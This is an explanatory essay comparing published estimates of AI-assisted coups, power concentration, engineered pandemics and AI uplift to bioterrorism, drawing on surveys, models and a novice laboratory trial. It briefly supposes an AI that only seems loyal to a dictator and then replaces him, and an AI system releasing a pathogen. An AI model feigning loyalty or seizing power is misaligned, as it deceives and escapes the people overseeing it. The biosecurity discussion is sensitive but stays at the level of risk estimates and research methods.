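This calculation is not a forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, a country could permanently outgrow the rest of the world only if it started with more than half of global output, gave up some of the gains from trade, and stopped its technology from spreading. A country could also grow far larger than all the others, without attacking them, by being the first to capture most of the sun's energy, though 80,000 Hours is unsure whether being first in space would give a lasting advantage.

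A coup would make world domination more likely. Davidson argued on the AXRP podcast that a democratic United States would probably not try to dominate everyone else, because many of its factions value trade and its allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, but a dictator could overrule them all. The second step therefore requires the probability of world domination after a coup, which Davidson doesn't estimate.

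The last step is making the regime permanent. Besides AI systems that carry on a dead ruler's values, 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might let states make commitments they can never break. A regime could then use threats to force others to recognise it forever, even without a single world government. The 80,000 Hours reading list includes *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

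The same technology could also protect democracy. Davidson thinks AI soldiers and officials could refuse to help with a coup more reliably than human ones, and could keep refusing unless most people wanted the system to change. If AI can keep the same goals for centuries, it matters a great deal whose goals it has when governments hand work over to it. But an AI that only seemed loyal to a dictator might eventually replace him.

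Davidson finds it easier to see how a coup could have very long-lasting effects than how an AI-assisted bioweapon attack by terrorists could. He says that many people want more power, very few want everyone dead, and it is hard to kill everyone with a pathogen. He adds that he hasn't thought about this comparison in depth.

Neither Davidson nor Kastner gives a separate probability that a coup in one country leads to control of the world, or that a world dictatorship becomes permanent. The closest figure is for the last step in Clare's 1 in 330 (0.3%) estimate, a step that combines beating all rivals with entrenching the regime. Davidson's 10% and Clare's 0.3% aren't directly comparable, because Clare's figure covers a century and regimes that begin in any country. But if they were parts of a single calculation, only about 3% of American coups would end in permanent totalitarianism, which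 shows how much of the disagreement could lie in the steps after the coup.

### Power that concentrates without a coup

Power could also end up in very few hands without anyone seizing it. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, Davidson's colleague and co-author, described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI that favours the technology companies running it. Hardly anyone has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts. They are getting richer and don't complain, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

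Hadshar expects this to come from a combination of power grabs, concentrated wealth and what she calls epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is going on. Her economic argument draws on the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamond revenue to neglect or exploit their citizens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its people productive and content.

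Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. One explanation is that its institutions were already strong when it began earning oil money, which would be good news for other democracies. The other is that it depends less on oil than the Gulf states or Equatorial Guinea do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gives rough figures for oil's share of revenue of about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, directly or indirectly, so if the second explanation is right, Norway's example gives little reason to expect democracies to survive that change.

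Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that almost nobody wants this, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar replied that change might be too fast for institutions to respond, or too confusing for people to see where it was heading. She doesn't think either is inevitable. AI could make it much easier to check facts, and manual workers might have more bargaining power for a while, because their jobs are harder to automate. Open models would help ordinary people understand events, but she expects the best models to stay in private or government hands, and the rich to be able to run far more copies.

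In her article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives no probability for the outcomes she describes, saying only that it is high enough to be very concerning. A figure would be hard to give because the outcomes range from a few people making every important decision to a fairly broad set of organisations that voters can no longer influence, and the probability depends on how much of that range is counted. Breaking the estimate into steps would also be difficult, because wealth helps people seize power, power helps them control information, and control of information helps them get richer. The steps therefore have no fixed order, and their probabilities rise and fall together.

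Hadshar and Davidson both take all three forces seriously, but she gives more weight to wealth and information. His 10% estimate covers only coups, so it leaves out futures like the one she describes, in which nobody breaks the law and elections take place on time.

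## How likely do researchers think a civilisation-ending engineered pandemic is?

Researchers have published more estimates for a civilisation-ending engineered pandemic than for coups or permanent dystopia, and they vary far more. Estimates for roughly the next hundred years range from about 1 in a million to 1 in 30. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because Ord counts any existential catastrophe, including a collapse that survivors never recover from, while several others count only extinction. But when two groups of forecasters answered the same extinction question in 2022, their medians still differed by a factor of a hundred.

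### Ord's 1 in 30

The highest of these estimates is Ord's 1 in 30 over the next century. He puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so he considers engineered pandemics over 300 times as great a threat to humanity's future.

The low figure for natural pandemics is based on how long humans have already survived. Ord explained the argument in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have been about 37%, which is unremarkable, so the risk was probably no higher than 1 in 2,000. Ord admits the argument fits modern pandemics imperfectly. Some changes have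 made people more vulnerable, while others, such as antibiotics and the germ theory of disease, have made them safer. He isn't sure how these changes balance out and assumes the risk is still roughly the same.

There is no such track record for engineered pathogens, so Ord reasons from intent. Evolution favours deadliness in a pathogen only when it helps the pathogen spread, but a weapons designer may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Ord expects little of the risk to come from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly to learn which natural threats to watch for. He thinks an escaped pathogen of this kind would be too similar to its natural relatives to kill everyone. He worries more about military programmes, which have the resources, and about cults or terrorists who want to kill everybody but have far less money and skill.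 As biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use, more people can try to make such a weapon, and the chance grows that one of them has that very rare motive.

This is a good argument that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, but it doesn't lead to any particular number. Even if they were a hundred times as dangerous, the risk would be only 1%. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the estimates in his table are subjective and that readers of the book needn't feel compelled to accept them. He published them because he thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher.

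The estimates also assume that people will do something about the risks. Ord said his 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes would be about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly went on ignoring them. He expects near misses to frighten governments into action as AI and biotechnology mature. If inaction also doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, his figure would rise from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 15, though he hasn't given one himself. People who quote 1 in 30 as the risk if nothing is done are therefore probably understating his view.

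Ord's book came out just as COVID-19 reached Britain and the United States in full force. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he reviewed what had changed since he wrote it, and much of it was discouraging. Countries pulled together for a few months and then split along the usual political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control did worse than he had expected, governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and gain-of-function research continued much as before. He also expected language models to add to the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities.

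On the other hand, scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least a couple of years. Ord was excited about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in a patient or in waste water, and about cleaning indoor air with better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. These defences work against both natural and engineered diseases, and research on them doesn't help an attacker.

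He concluded that the picture for pandemics was "mixed", with no clear rise or fall in risk, and that none of his estimates had moved very far. He gave no new number. Because he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, the risk could have changed noticeably without altering the figure in the table.

### A questionnaire at a conference

Before Ord's book, the usual source for a number was the small 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe how it worked. They circulated an informal questionnaire among the participants at a four-day conference in Oxford that July, and asked for best guesses about disasters before 2100. For pandemics, the question was how many people the single biggest one would kill. The median answers were:

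| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one forty times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing each figure by the one before gives a rough idea of how they expected a disaster to grow, though the median answers to different questions may come from different people. By this measure, they expected about a third of engineered pandemics that killed a million people to go on to kill a billion, and a fifth of those to end in extinction. For natural pandemics the fractions are a twelfth and a hundredth. The high figure for extinction thus depends heavily on a belief that very large engineered pandemics are hard to survive. Ord's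 argument about intent would support this belief if the designer wanted to kill everyone, but not if a weapon meant for one country spread beyond it.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box empty because they thought the probability was zero, and excluding those people would raise the medians. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when its possible causes are listed separately. If all 13 participants answered a question, its median was the seventh-highest answer, and replacing a couple of participants could have changed it.

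An engineered pandemic that kills over a million people, the event given a 30% chance, may already have happened. Ord said in his 2024 talk that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and that it may have killed more than 25 million people. It would count as engineered if it escaped after researchers had modified the virus, but not if they had only collected it from bats.

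Sandberg and Bostrom also asked which dangers their list had missed. Several people named a totalitarian world government, but nobody estimated its probability.

### Estimates far below Ord's

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published much lower figures in *Existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity* (2017), a paper in the journal Health Security. According to Aird, who included them in his database, they gave biowarfare and bioterrorism together a 0.00019% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any one year. Over a century this comes to about 0.019%, or 1 in 5,300, which is roughly 175 times lower than Ord's estimate. (The difference isn't a matter of rival camps. Snyder-Beattie worked with Ord on the argument from humanity's long survival.)

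Their figure for deliberate attacks is an extrapolation from a power law, a pattern in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed proportion. If N(x) is the number of attacks per year that kill at least x people, then

N(x) = N(x₀) × (x₀ / x)^α

where x₀ is some death toll for which there are records, and α describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get bigger. To take invented numbers, suppose an attack that kills at least a thousand people happens once a decade and α is 0.5. A death toll of a billion is a million times larger, so attacks on that scale would be a thousand times rarer, with a chance of 0.01% a year. The last step is to multiply by the chance that such a disaster would permanently end civilisation. If that is one in ten, the result is 0.001% a year.

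Unlike Ord's method, this one at least starts from past events. But if α were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the answer would be about sixteen times lower, and there are too few historical attacks to determine α very precisely. The formula also assumes that attackers in 2090 will be like those of the past, while the worry about engineered pandemics is that future attackers will have much better tools. It would be reasonable to start with a figure calculated this way and raise it to account for new technology, but nobody knows by how much.

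Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave a separate range for existential catastrophe from a global pandemic, from 0.0000016% to 0.008% a year, a 5,000-fold difference. Aird thought this range probably covered only natural pandemics, but wasn't sure it excluded accidental releases of engineered pathogens. If it includes them, its upper end, about 0.8% over a century, is about a quarter of Ord's figure.

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report estimated the risk from synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems. Their main concern was a pathogen made to attack people or an essential part of the ecosystem, whether it came from an army, a terrorist group or a laboratory leak. Aird's database records their estimate as a 0.0001% chance of "infinite impact" over a hundred years, or one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same estimate as 0.01%, a hundred times higher.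 Aird also lists 0.0001% for ordinary pandemics, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong row.

Neither version deserves much weight. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) call their numbers placeholders in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, the summary of their report, and hoped to replace them using expert elicitation and simulations. They list the danger of relying on synthetic biologists to judge the risks of synthetic biology as one of the field's main uncertainties. People who make a living from a technology may play down its risks, and people who study catastrophes may exaggerate them.

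James Fodor's estimate of 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, was a direct reply to Ord in 2020. It is a decomposition estimate for human extinction over the next hundred years, and Fodor showed the whole calculation:

- A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible: 1%
- Someone could make it with the technology of the next century: 10%
- A person or organisation actually produces and releases it: 20%
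- Public health measures fail in all the major countries: 10%
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late: 10%

Fodor's main reason for the 1% is that even a disease that killed 90% of people would leave hundreds of millions alive, far more than the few thousand a species needs to survive. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to combine extreme lethality with properties that may well be incompatible with it. He also thinks far more people will use cheap biotechnology to prevent disease than to cause it, and that Ord neglects this.

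Fodor's calculation is much easier to dispute than Ord's single number because critics can challenge each step. A critic could argue, for example, that the last two probabilities are too low, because a pathogen capable of killing everyone would almost by definition be hard to stop with quarantines and vaccines. Setting both to 50% would make the result 25 times higher, or 0.005%. Tripling all five original probabilities would make it about 0.05%. Fodor warned readers not to take his estimates very seriously and said he offered them to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Part of that disagreement arises because Fodor left out disasters in which people survive but civilisation never recovers. But he would have to think such a collapse thousands of times more likely than extinction to get near Ord's 1 in 30.

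### What forecasters said in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post Williams wrote with the institute, reports the biological results. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The organisers recruited the experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than biologists or public health officials in general.

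Participants first made forecasts alone and were encouraged to write down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, which discussed the questions and tried to agree. Each team wrote up the best argument for its median forecast and the case for higher and lower ones. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the main results are the medians from the final stage.

The organisers feared that if 169 participants spent months explaining to one another how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity, one of them might write down a dangerous idea. So they left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey at the beginning and again at the end, without requesting reasons. The main tournament still included a less extreme question, about a pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population.

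These are the final medians for engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups were much closer on natural pathogens. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that one would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and experts gave 0.85%. Their median estimates for extinction were 0.0018% and 0.01%, respectively.

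Most of the hundredfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters on extinction from engineered pathogens comes from what they expected to happen after a catastrophe had begun. Their estimates of the chance that such a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity differed by less than a factor of four. But the experts thought extinction was a third as likely as a catastrophe of that size, while the superforecasters thought it was an eightieth as likely. The superforecasters apparently thought that almost any pandemic would leave plenty of survivors, while the experts thought a pathogen bad enough to kill 800 million people might well kill nearly everybody. The survey didn't ask either group for its reasons.

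The experts' medians also come from very few people. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, so their 1% median is the fourth-highest of seven answers. The experts' median for extinction rose slightly during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by about a factor of ten. The experts' rise could easily be due to which seven stayed. Dropout is a harder explanation to support for the superforecasters' fall, since 73 of the 89 finished.

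The experts' other forecasts don't fit easily with their estimate of extinction risk. They expected 3.4 biological weapons attacks by 2050 that would each kill more than a thousand people, while the superforecasters expected two. Yet the experts' median forecast for attacks that would kill more than 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19 (0.15 by states and 0.038 by others). Both groups expected fewer than one laboratory escape that would kill over a thousand. These forecasts can be consistent with a 1% chance of extinction if the danger comes mostly after 2050 or from something the organisers didn't ask about. Williams suggests one such route, a release by an AI system, but she also raises the possibility that one or both groups didn't connect their overall estimates to their estimates for particular routes.

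In their written arguments about biological weapons, many participants doubted that states or terrorists would have much use for a weapon they couldn't aim when bombs and bullets were available. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent, that a few groups might want to kill indiscriminately, and that technology would make biological weapons cheaper and perhaps easier to target. The teams also disagreed about the historical record. Most counted only successful attacks, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions, so their estimates on those questions had to come entirely from judgement.

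Both groups thought pathogens less likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. Ord, by contrast, rates engineered pandemics over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Both of his estimates include collapse without extinction, so his broader definition probably doesn't explain the reversal.

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next century above 1 in 10,000, and potentially as high as 1 in 100. The tournament's two medians for engineered pathogens were the same two figures, with the superforecasters giving the lower one. Readers who trust the superforecasters' record of accuracy will lean towards their estimate, but that record comes mostly from questions that resolved quickly.

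### Does Ord's number have enough support?

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that *The Precipice* doesn't justify its estimate of 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he searches the book's pandemics chapter for support and finds mostly familiar facts that sceptics also accept.

Ord lists several cases of pathogens escaping from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would permanently end civilisation. The worst outcome modelled in a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, which the American government commissioned in 2014, was 80 million deaths, or about 1% of the world's population.

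Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. A weapons expert Thorstad quotes concluded that after twenty years the Soviets still had nothing that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggests that, as a deterrent, states might build a pathogen capable of threatening everyone. Thorstad thinks this suggestion needs far more than the single sentence Ord gives it, particularly because nuclear weapons already deter and, unlike a pathogen, can be aimed.

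Among small groups, Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried unsuccessfully to weaponise anthrax. Ord says the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false, and argues that a group's wish to kill everyone is not evidence that it could. Ord asks what will happen when people like this are able to create a global pandemic, and Thorstad answers that "questions are not arguments". Thorstad cites researchers who expect a bioterrorist attack to involve an imperfect pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

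Thorstad is right that the chapter doesn't justify 1 in 30, but Ord never said it did, and the lack of a good argument for that figure doesn't support one as low as one in a million. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with Ord because most imaginable events have a vanishingly small chance of ending civilisation. That is a fair starting point for an event picked at random, but less convincing for a weapon that someone might design for the purpose, using technology that is improving quickly.

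A commenter on the post, Steven, pointed out that much of Thorstad's evidence is about the wrong period. Ord's estimate covers a century, and what Soviet scientists managed in 1985, or what amateur biologists can do now, may be a poor guide to what either could do in 2085. Nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. Another commenter agreed only in part, because one could, for instance, check whether laboratory accidents have become more common as genetic sequencing got cheaper, and project that trend forward. Vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so better technology won't necessarily increase the risk. This commenter expected the risk to rise but still found Ord's 3% estimate ad hoc and opaque. Both judgements seem about right.

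Secrecy may be the best explanation for why the published case is so thin. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get effective altruists, members of the movement Ord helped to start, to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. Some of them may have had good reason not to, because a researcher who wanted to show convincingly that a pathogen could kill almost everyone might have to describe it and explain how to make it, which would help anyone who wanted to do so. The tournament's organisers went without the reasoning behind their most important biological forecasts because of this risk. If responsible researchers keep such findings to themselves, the public literature will look much the same whether or not the danger is real, so its gaps are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

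But they aren't evidence that the risk is high either. Secrecy is no reason to believe 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000, and it protects bad arguments from criticism as well as good ones. It may also hide reassuring findings, because a scientist who discovers why a certain kind of weapon doesn't work might keep quiet for fear of helping someone fix it. If there is hidden evidence, specialists in biological weapons are more likely than philosophers to have seen it, and Thorstad says most of them are sceptical of figures as high as Ord's. The seven biorisk experts in the tournament were less sceptical, but even their median estimate for extinction was less than a third of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe.

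## How likely is a mass-casualty epidemic caused by people, and how much does AI add?

Forecasters put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at about 0.3% a year. Published estimates of what AI could add range from about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year, and all of them assume that AI reaches some stated level of ability. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or about one person in 80,000, would be far smaller than the civilisation-ending pandemic to which Ord gave a 1 in 30 chance.

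### The 2025 survey

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely such an epidemic would be in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute's 2022 tournament had only 14 biorisk experts.

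Participants first estimated the yearly risk without being told anything about AI. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had reached some level of ability by early 2026. These are the main medians for the experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study:

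| Assumption | Yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', but its summary gives no separate figures for them. Its charts show 95% confidence intervals for the experts' medians. These intervals indicate how precisely the survey measured the middle answer, and they can be narrow even when individual experts disagree widely.

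A later survey by the institute shows the disagreement more clearly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to a very similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

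### What the safeguards included

The 0.4% in the table assumes two safeguards. The first is a set of rules requiring the most capable AI models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The second is a law in every major economy requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert expected AI to add about a tenth as much risk as it would without them.

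The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects closed weights as well as jailbreak protection and screening. In its key findings, the institute attributes the drop to jailbreak protection and screening, and it mentions closed weights only further down. It treats closed weights and jailbreak protection as a single measure, so the drop is not an estimate of what keeping weights closed would achieve on its own. TIME, which had early access to the study, listed limits on open-weight models separately from jailbreak protection but gave no number for either.

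The effects of jailbreak protection and closed weights might be hard to separate. Jailbreak protection does little for a model whose weights are public, because users can remove it. Closed weights also do less if the developer's filters are easy to fool. Much of the benefit may come from having both, so there may be no single correct way to divide it between them. The experts could still have estimated the risk with screening alone, and then with screening and closed models, which would have been more useful to people arguing about open weights.

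Screening is still voluntary in the United States. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed a bill that would make it a federal requirement. But the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI design tools might soon produce harmful sequences that don't resemble any of them. The experts' 0.4% estimate is therefore for a world with stricter rules than today's, and perhaps better screening technology.

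### The test that AI had already passed

The troubleshooting test in the survey is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists, and most participants expected this after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, researchers at the pandemic-prevention charity SecureBio published results showing that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

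TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". The reasoning is that the experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, five times their 0.3% baseline, and AI has passed it. The baseline fits this reading because, as an average over futures in which AI passed and futures in which it failed, it implies at most a 20% chance of passing, even if the risk were zero when AI failed. The baseline therefore mostly covered futures in which AI had not passed by early 2026, which are no longer possible.

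But someone who learns that AI has passed a test at least five years early could conclude either that AI is more dangerous than they thought or that the test was easier than they thought. When the experts imagined an AI that could match top virologists, they may have pictured one that was also far better than existing models at everything else. This could explain why the median expert estimated a higher risk if AI passed a test on a computer than if it enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, even though the second seems much closer to an attack.

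The survey by Parry and colleagues is the nearest thing to a check. The institute ran it after August 2025, months after the test results became public, and the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. That median should have been slightly higher even without the news about AI, because the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, so this doesn't show that the original experts would have kept their estimate at 0.3%. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask them again. Still, the survey is a good reason not to quote 1.5% as the current risk.

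The misjudged date also casts doubt on the baseline. People who thought this ability was five or more years away were probably imagining much weaker AI in 2028 than the world will have. Correcting that mistake should raise their risk estimate, though by less than the headline fivefold increase if the test is a poor measure of danger.

### From a laboratory result to a death toll

The survey shows what experts believe but gives little idea of how they got from an AI capability to a probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to make each step explicit. He considers only lone attackers and very small groups who make a virus to cause an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. He thus includes fewer kinds of perpetrators than the survey does, but also counts smaller outbreaks.

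He starts with the number of people who might have the ability to make a virus, and estimates how many could do it in a laboratory, get past the other practical obstacles and want to try. He then estimates how AI would change this if it crossed two thresholds. The first is a laboratory trial in which AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. The second is a test in which judges from the national security field rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Where AI changes an estimate, the table shows the figure before and after:

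| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

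The last row is the product of the four above it. The three groups add up to a yearly chance of an attack of about 0.8% without the AI help and 5.7% with it. Righetti thinks about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which lowers the figures to about 0.16% and 1.1%. His own results, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he runs many simulations with varying inputs instead of multiplying the central values once.

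In his model, AI raises the number of people able to make a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but it raises the risk only sevenfold. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI because he thinks they are the most likely to try, but AI only doubles their ability. Most of the added risk comes from science and engineering graduates.

A laboratory trial could measure only some of these changes. Righetti also assumes that graduates and other people would be twice as willing to try if AI made success more likely. That is plausible, but a trial can't test it with volunteers who mean no harm. Without this assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%.

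Nobody knows the original level of willingness very well either. For attacks with ricin, a poison, public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend one. A similar thirtyfold error in the estimated willingness to cause an epidemic would change the final risk estimate thirtyfold.

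Righetti converts the increase in risk into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. These figures are averages over many years. In about 99 years out of 100, no such epidemic would happen, and in the remaining one it might kill millions. Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the 0.9-point increase in risk gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic.

Yet Righetti puts the average death toll of an epidemic at about 2.5 million, based mostly on the severity of natural ones. At that toll, an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk would mean 22,500 more deaths a year. This is higher than the 12,000 difference between his estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 because those are medians from the simulations, although he calls them expected deaths. A few simulations in which the risk and the death toll are both very high raise the mean well above the median. So 12,000 is probably too low for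 weighing the deaths against the benefits of AI, even if all of Righetti's assumptions are right.

His 90% ranges with AI help are very wide: 0.15% to 13% a year for the risk, and 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. But they had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Some of them gave ranges for the same quantity that didn't overlap.

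If AI could also help discover new viruses, Righetti estimates that the yearly risk would rise only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the average epidemic would be four times as deadly, and expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year. On his assumptions, AI that teaches existing skills mainly makes epidemics more frequent, and adding help with discovery mainly makes them deadlier. All of these figures leave out the effect of any new safeguards.

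### What happened when novices used AI

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the kind of trial needed for Righetti's model, with Righetti as one of the senior authors. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

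Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks (four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (five people). This difference means very little, and the trial couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

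The pooled estimate for the core sequence was about 1.3. If AI multiplied everyone's ability by 1.3 in Righetti's model and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.2%. This is only an illustration, because the trial differed from the one he specified, but it shows how far the mid-2025 models were from the ability he assumes when he estimates a risk of 1%.

The results on computers were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions with or without AI. Those with AI got over 17% right and those without it about 5%, so AI raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the scores were 28% and 5%. However, AI made no clear difference on a set of long-form virology questions. Good answers to short questions are evidently not enough to get a novice through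 weeks of practical work, so a pass on a virology test is weak evidence that the risk has risen fivefold.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that some participants failed because the AI had given them bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions.

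This makes the trial much less reassuring about current AI. The quality of AI advice has already improved, though tacit knowledge may change slowly. The reanalysis still doesn't show how many novices would succeed with a 2026 model, because people who got better advice might have failed at the practical work. A new trial could show this, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect it might find a larger effect.

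### How forecasters reacted

Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial before anyone knew them. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%. All three groups thought AI would help much more than it did.

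Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial results. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The estimates also moved much closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of this may be conformity.

Respondents to the later survey also estimated how the results of a future trial would affect the risk. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%, very close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier survey gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two surveys therefore agree quite well about the danger of AI that gives novices practical skill. They also suggest that a fivefold improvement in laboratory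 success would roughly double the risk, much less than the fivefold increase in risk that the earlier experts had expected from a computer test.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues. The predictions may be too low, since forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test. However, they had also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

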